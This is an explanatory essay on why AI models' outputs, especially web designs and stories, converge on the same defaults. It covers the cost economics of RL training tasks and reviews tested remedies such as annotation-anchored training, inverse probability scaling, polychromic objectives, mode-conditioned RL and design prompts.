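Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) that AI companies should buy fewer, better tasks. They write that, with a fixed budget, making more tasks means each one is less informative and covers "a narrower slice of the task distribution". They published this on the website of Mechanize, which Dataconomy describes as a startup creating a small number of high-fidelity environments. Mechanize therefore stands to gain if its customers are persuaded.

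The argument turns on what it costs to use a task after buying it. Erdil and colleagues assume that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens, that the model makes 64 attempts at each task, and that a million tokens cost $15, the price of output from the model Grok 4 in August 2025:

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task per training run

If a company uses the task in five runs, computing costs $2,400. Erdil and colleagues compare saving money on such a task to "putting cheap tires on a Ferrari".

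The 500,000-token figure was a forecast for a year ahead. At the time, they estimated that a typical attempt used about 100,000 tokens, which gives $96 per run, or $480 for five. That matches their advice that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient.

The cost of computing affects how much variety a budget can buy. Suppose a company has $1 million to spend on tasks and the computing to use them. If each task costs $100 to buy and $2,400 in computing to use, the company can afford 400 tasks. If the purchase price rises to $2,400, it can afford 208. The purchase price is 24 times higher, but the number of tasks falls only by about half. If the 400 cheap tasks came from a handful of templates, 208 hand-made ones could easily be more varied.

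This depends heavily on the price of computing. Erdil and colleagues use the $15 a customer paid, on the grounds that the company could have sold the same capacity at that price. A company with spare capacity would have a lower cost. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, whereas Mechanize's figure works out at $7.50 per attempt. A commenter on the Redwood post thought its estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. At $10 of computing per run and five runs, the $1 million would buy about 6,700 cheap tasks or 408 expensive ones, and the case for hand-made tasks would be much weaker.

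Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, companies would favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task for their leading models. Barber and Denain's 18 interviews, published before the year was up, partly support this. Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, so the top of the range was close to the prediction and the bottom was about a tenth of it. One founder said $20,000 "would be rare but possible". There seems to be no later published price that would settle whether the prediction was right.

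In the interviews, the most common demand from buyers was for graders that a model can't cheat, followed by tasks of suitable difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, because it learns nothing from a task that it always fails. One researcher who mentioned diversity meant "diversity in the difficulty of the tasks". Another wanted tasks that build on common skills and said they "should be similar to each other". That is good advice for teaching a skill step by step, but it conflicts with the idea that companies should make their environments as different as possible.

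Companies also spend heavily on copies of existing websites. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that these usually cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds to train its ChatGPT agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that better copies of complicated products such as Slack can cost about $300,000. These purchases give agents a wider range of sites to operate, but they don't reward models for designing more varied sites.

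Hand-made tasks could make a model's outputs less alike if the people who made them had different tastes and graded answers accordingly. Mechanize expects companies to rely more on full-time experts who spend months on their tasks, and less on large numbers of low-paid contractors. That might produce richer tasks but leave fewer people deciding what a good answer looks like. Many tasks also don't grade for taste at all. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a coding problem may have many solutions that pass its tests, some better designed than others, but that design is hard to grade. A company could buy thousands of these tasks, and the model might still make its default design decisions.

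## Trials of remedies

Adding environments might reduce sameness, but researchers have not measured its effect on variety. They have more directly tested changing the examples a model learns from and changing what reinforcement learning (RL) rewards. Both can widen the range of answers to a single prompt, but they sometimes lower quality. Changing the instructions in the prompt is much easier, but it often replaces one default with another.

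### Broader examples

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested whether broader training data produces broader outputs. They started with two million short synthetic stories, each labelled with a topic and a persona, and drew training sets of about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The same thing happened when they varied the number of personas.

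The claim about environments predicts a similar result, since the data became more varied but not larger. But the models were trained on short stories and tested on writing them, so the result doesn't show that narrow data affects unrelated requests.

Adding more examples from one standard collection of instructions made the models' stories less varied. Springer and colleagues explain that when a model fits its examples more closely, it also copies their narrow range more closely. They also found that in two families of open models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models usually told less varied ones. The same explanation could account for this reversal.

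Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of subject from the writing:

P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) × Q(y|x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and z is a short list of tags describing the response. R is the probability of choosing those tags, and Q is the probability of writing the response once the tags are fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both. The remedy tries to keep R as it was in the base model and change only Q, in four steps:

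1. Another language model writes tags for each passage of the pretraining text. For a passage in which a Mrs. Sinclair leaves for the city, the tags include "family relationships" and "departure".
2. The new model trains on the tags and passages together, so it learns which subjects tend to follow a given text.
3. During SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags and a response. Training corrects the model's errors in the response and ignores its errors in the tags.
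4. When someone uses the model, it writes tags and then a response, and the user sees only the response.

The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and asked them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes. The table shows the average entropy of those labels (higher means more varied). The last column shows the share of the usual loss of variety that the method avoided.

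| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

After annotation-anchored training, the largest model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. A language model judge also rated the stories as more varied at a given level of quality. The published samples are less impressive. One ordinary story introduces a girl named Alice with "a heart as vast as the ocean", while an annotation-anchored one describes a place where "humans became less relatable to one another". The second is less predictable but also less coherent, though models this small struggle to write good stories with any method.

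The main drawback is that a developer has to add the tags during pretraining. When the researchers used the method on models with ordinary pretraining, variety stayed close to the level after ordinary SFT. Variety also fell to 7.01 in the largest model when they left out the tags when using the model. They didn't follow SFT with preference training or RL, so the tags themselves might still become repetitive in a finished assistant.

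Remedies for existing models include better examples, which recovered some of the lost variety in Olmo 3, and different preference pairs. DivPO builds pairs in which the preferred answer is rare and good and the rejected one is common and poor. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested DivPO on Qwen3-8B as an alternative to its own method. DivPO doubled the average embedding distance between answers to an open-ended request, from 0.132 to 0.274, and slightly raised accuracy on general tests.

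The same paper also compared two sets of training prompts. It trained the model separately on each with DARLING, an RL method that rewards both quality and variety. One set had 10,000 prompts from real conversations, and the other had 10,000 from a mixture of general instructions and open-ended requests. Across four tasks, the average distance was 0.229 for the conversations and 0.312 for the mixture. All of that advantage came from one task, proposing research papers, where the mixture's quality score was only 2.33, compared with 4.03 for the conversations. On the other three tasks, the mixture averaged slightly lower, at 0.235 against 0.242, so it brought no clear benefit.

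### Whose taste the grader learns

A grader can also rely on a narrow set of examples. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (September 2026) described three RL runs in which a model wrote programs that painted a hibiscus. Two judges supplied most of the reward. One compared each painting with four examples from a pool of 178 that one person had chosen, and the other was a model trained to predict people's preferences in general.

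The paintings grew more alike within every run. The author blames the pool, which contained only hibiscuses, and suggests diversifying it, but did not test this. Some similarity was inevitable because the model had to paint the same flower every time.

Judging by eye, the author found that the run that relied only on general preferences converged the most, even though it was the shortest, and that the run that gave most weight to the hand-picked pool stayed the most varied. This fits the idea that averaging many people's tastes narrows a model's output, but it is one person's impression of three runs.

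Thais Castello Branco proposes recording who holds each preference so that training can preserve different tastes, according to AI Engineer's account of the talk. When two designers disagree about style, the data should keep both opinions, but if they disagree about whether a heading lines up with the text below it, one is probably wrong and a reviewer should check. Castello Branco's company sells this kind of data and says it works with over a thousand experts, but the talk includes no measurement of the effect on a model's outputs.

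### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling to stop RL from favouring an answer merely because it is already common. The method groups a batch of attempts by outcome and divides each attempt's reward by its outcome's share of the batch, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The table shows the method applied to the earlier batch of ten pages for a coffee roaster, using group relative policy optimization.

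| Page | Number in batch | Original reward | Divided by share | Usual adjusted score | New adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 5 | 1 | 2.00 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Split | 3 | 1 | 3.33 | +0.50 | +1.15 |
| Broken | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.73 |

Training now reinforces only the split page, because the centred one is already common enough. In the simplified mathematics, the probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards, so the two working layouts end up equally common. A small difference in reward has only a small effect. If a grader gave the two layouts 0.81 and 0.80, their shares would be 50.3% and 49.7%.

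Having a model produce outputs in proportion to their scores is less attractive when the grader gives partial credit. If one excellent layout scores 1 and nine mediocre ones score 0.4 each, the excellent layout would appear only 22% of the time. A developer could avoid this by giving no reward to layouts below a certain standard.

The method did well on problems with many valid answers. In Sinha and colleagues' three puzzles, the share of valid answers the model found rose from 16.0% to 43.9%, from 31.6% to 90.0% and from 9.5% to 60.7%. They also used the method to search for drug-like molecules. With 10,000 evaluations, it found 7,371 different molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for an established method. At a stricter threshold, it found 1,580 and the established method found 418.

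The results depend on batch size, because small batches give a poor estimate of how common each outcome is. On the first puzzle, the model found only 17.6% of the valid answers with batches of four. Batches of 16 gave the best result, and larger ones did not reliably improve on it.

The method would be harder to use for stories or web pages, because identical molecules are easy to recognise but two stories almost never match word for word. If all ten stories in a batch count as different, each has a share of one tenth, so the method multiplies every reward by ten. Group relative policy optimization then rescales the rewards, which cancels the change. The developer would have to group stories by plot, or pages by layout, and the method would add variety only between those groups. In one of the grid experiments, the trained model reached both endpoints about equally often but used only a few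 of the possible routes to each.

### Rewarding a set of attempts

A polychromic objective scores several attempts together. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the set's average reward by its diversity, which is the fraction of attempts that are distinct, or zero if they are all the same. For four attempts at the roaster's page, this gives:

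| Set of four pages | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work and share one layout | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All work, with two layouts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Three work, all four layouts differ | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Training compares these scores with those of other sets and gives every attempt in a set the same credit, so in the last row it would reinforce the broken page along with the working ones. This is meant to keep the model trying approaches that don't succeed yet, but it can also preserve mistakes.

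In one experiment, a model had to find triangles in networks that it couldn't see directly. Before any RL, it produced 57 valid triangles, all distinct. After standard RL, it produced 84, but only 48 were distinct. With the polychromic objective, it produced 77, of which 76 were distinct.

Hamid and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks in small grid worlds, counting two attempts as distinct if the agent visited different sets of rooms. When the agents were moved to new starting rooms, those trained with the polychromic objective had the highest success rate on all five tasks. On one task, they succeeded 60.6% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the standard version of the same RL method and 41.3% for the next-best alternative. Rewarding varied attempts thus helped the agents succeed from new starting rooms without adding any environments.

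The method needs many extra attempts and an environment that can restart from a point partway through a task. Like inverse probability scaling, it also needs a rule for deciding when two attempts are different. That rule is simple to write for an agent that moves between rooms, but much harder to write for landing pages.

### Giving the model numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* avoids the need for fixed categories by rewarding embedding distance. Its method, mode-conditioned RL, works as follows:

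1. The model answers a request six times under six system prompts, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
2. A reward model scores each answer for quality.
3. The researchers set a pass mark for each request, based on the scores of five answers from the original model.
4. An answer that reaches the pass mark earns a bonus, which grows with its distance from the most similar of the other five answers.
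5. Answers lose reward if they are too long, switch language or have formatting faults.
6. Group relative policy optimization uses the resulting totals to update the model.

Each answer's bonus depends on its distance from the most similar other answer, so one unusual answer can't earn a bonus for the whole group. If two roles give identical answers, neither gets a bonus, however different the other four are. The pass mark prevents nonsense from earning a bonus. A version trained only for variety produced the most varied answers, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

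The full method raised the average distance between Qwen3-8B's answers to an open-ended request from 0.132 to 0.482, and the effective number of answers from 1.8 to 4.4. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. Most of the gain came from training, since the numbered prompts alone had much less effect.

The evidence about quality is mixed. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but two of the tests accounted for more than four fifths of the gain. With written reasoning switched on, the gain shrank to one percentage point. The tests did not use the roles, so the scores don't measure the quality of the varied answers.

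Where the varied answers were scored for quality, it rose on one task, NoveltyBench, and fell slightly on two. With reasoning switched on, the NoveltyBench answers became far more varied, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On the open-ended requests, the average distance between answers to the same request reached 0.909, which means a similarity of only about 0.09. Answers to the same question usually have more in common than that, so some of them probably strayed from it.

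One published example also suggests that the roles can share a new habit. Asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model named six different books, but they included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, which all contain "night" in the title.

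### Telling the model to be original

Anthropic's guide to web design, by Rajasekaran, offers a much simpler remedy, a prompt that tells Claude to think separately about typefaces, colour, motion and backgrounds. The prompt also suggests sources of inspiration, such as the colour themes of code editors, and lists common choices to avoid. The guide shows a landing page, a blog post and an administration table, each made with and without the prompt. According to the guide, the versions made with the prompt look more distinctive, but it shows only one pair per request, so readers cannot tell whether pages generated from the same request would vary.

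Banning the typeface Inter is not enough to stop Claude from settling on another favourite, as the prompt's warning about Space Grotesk shows. Another prompt in the guide recommends Space Grotesk for pages with a "code aesthetic".

A ban can even make pages more alike. Suppose a model uses Inter on 60% of its pages, Space Grotesk on 30%, and ten other typefaces on 1% each. The chance that two pages share a typeface is the sum of the squared shares, or about 45%. If Inter is banned and the other typefaces keep the same proportions relative to each other, Space Grotesk's share rises to 75% and the chance of a match rises to about 57%.

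Anthropic put a stronger warning in an earlier version of its frontend-design skill, a set of instructions that Claude loads when it builds an interface. Anthropic told Claude that "No design should be the same" and that it should "NEVER converge on common choices" such as the font Space Grotesk across generations. Claude can't reliably follow that instruction when each page comes from a separate conversation, because it can't see the pages it made earlier or is making for other people to check whether a choice is a repeat.

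An instruction to be unexpected can at best make Claude's choices more evenly spread. Even if Claude chose among ten typefaces with equal probability, two pages would match 10% of the time, and ten pages would all have different typefaces only 0.04% of the time. In practice, the choices may be far less even, because every conversation starts from the same instruction. If Space Grotesk is the model's most likely response to that instruction, the model will keep choosing it.

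The version of the skill listed in a public registry in November 2026 handles this better. Anthropic now has Claude write a short design plan, compare it with what it would produce for a similar request, and revise the plan before building the page if the two are alike. Anthropic also suggests keeping notes on designs Claude has already tried. Notes can work where the earlier instruction couldn't because they give the model a record of its previous choices. They would help one customer get a series of different pages, but they wouldn't make that customer's pages differ from other customers' pages.

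The new skill also describes the looks now common in AI-generated designs. Besides the cream background with a terracotta accent, it lists near-black pages with one bright accent, newspaper-like pages with thin lines and dense columns, and pages made of identical rounded cards. It also lists stock details, such as labels in capitals above every heading. The skill identifies one common terracotta shade as Anthropic's own accent colour, so the resemblance between Claude's house style and the company's branding looks less like a coincidence.

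The newspaper look resembles the "editorial/magazine" tone that the earlier skill suggested. The remedy may therefore have helped create a new default, though the model could have learned that look elsewhere. The risk grows as more people use the skill, because people who all give Claude the same examples of originality may get similar results. Anthropic lists more than 1.1 million installs.

### Asking for something specific, or for several things

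Users can avoid a model's default style by specifying exactly what they want. Muzli's *Claude Design, One Week In* recommends this over telling the model not to use cream. Its example prompt specifies pale silver-grey tones that deepen into blue-grey, corners with a four-pixel radius, and a square, angular sans-serif typeface. The variety then comes from the users, so it lasts only while they ask for different things.

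For users without a design in mind, jc-aiwiki's *claude prompting best practices* recommends asking the model to propose four options before building one. According to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, the built-in prompt of Anthropic's design tool similarly calls for at least three variations, starting with simple designs and becoming more adventurous. When a model writes several options in one response, it can make the later ones different because the earlier ones are in its context.

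The 2025 paper "Verbalized Sampling" proposes the method of that name as a remedy for typicality bias. Here too, the user asks the model for several possible answers, along with their probabilities, instead of only the most likely one. For a metaphor about time, the model might list a river, a thief and a sculptor, and the user or a program could then pick one at random.

Springer and colleagues asked finished chat models to write several stories in one response and make them different. The stories were more varied than those from separate requests, but less varied than the base models' stories. Asking for several ideas at once may also give different users the same list of ideas. If everyone receives the same five and picks one at random, two users will still choose the same one 20% of the time.

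Adding randomness through a prompt can be less effective. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested String Seed of Thought, which has the model write random strings in its reasoning and use them to choose an answer. With reasoning switched on, the average distance between answers to open-ended requests rose only from 0.136 to 0.178. On NoveltyBench, variety fell slightly and the quality score dropped from 4.90 to 0.46. The test used a small model, and a larger one might follow the procedure better.

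### A wider range or a new favourite

A remedy widens a model's range if the model then uses the remaining options more evenly. If the remedy only makes the old favourite rarer, another may have replaced it. Counting cream pages or lighthouses before and after a change would not detect this. Similarly, removing the goblin reward could reduce mentions of goblins without making the rest of the model's language more varied.

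| Remedy | Tested on | Effect on range | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation-anchored training | Stories and chat requests | Wider | Needs tags during pretraining |
| Inverse probability scaling | Grids, puzzles and molecules | Wider | Needs a way to group outcomes |
| Polychromic objective | Grid worlds and triangles | Wider | Can reinforce failed attempts |
| Mode-conditioned RL | Open-ended requests and research ideas | Wider on most tasks | Lower quality on some tasks |
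| Several answers in one response | Stories | Somewhat wider | Separate users may get the same list |
| Banning a favourite | Web pages, without measuring variety | Often a new favourite | Can make outputs more alike |

The training methods have the best evidence, but researchers mostly measured variety among answers to one prompt. Many complaints about design are about similarity across different prompts. For example, suppose mode-conditioned RL taught each of six roles its own layout, with role 4 always putting a timeline at the top of the page. The model could then produce six layouts for a coffee roaster, and the same six for a bank and a dry cleaner. The mode-conditioned RL paper reports that some roles did develop recognisable patterns.

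The researchers did not test any of the four training methods on interface design. Anthropic wrote its instructions for interface design, but its guide offers three pairs of pages and no measurement of variety. Researchers could test the instructions fairly easily with Kombai's benchmark, by giving a model the same 160 briefs with and without them and checking whether its creative range increased or its pages merely shared a different layout.

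### When outputs should be alike

More variety is not always an improvement. Albert Einstein has only one date of birth, so a model that gives ten different dates is wrong at least nine times. Many programs can solve the same problem, but a large project is easier to maintain when its files follow the same conventions. A familiar style also makes unusual code easier to notice and check.

Design needs consistency too. The pages of the roaster's website should look as if they belong together, even if they look nothing like the bank's. Castello Branco's proposed brand test rewards this consistency, and Rajasekaran's guide includes a prompt that sets one theme for every page.

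A useful remedy should let people choose what varies. Mode-conditioned RL does this by leaving out the role when the user wants a single ordinary answer. Springer and colleagues suggest using tags only for choices that the prompt leaves open. In mathematics, for example, the tags could describe a proof strategy, so that the model tries different methods without being encouraged to give different final answers.

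The methods that change the reward differ in their effects when only one answer is correct. Inverse probability scaling does no harm, because every wrong answer still earns zero. The polychromic objective could do considerable harm if it counted different final answers as diversity. Four identical correct answers would score zero, while two correct answers and two different mistakes would score 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375, so training would favour the set with the mistakes.
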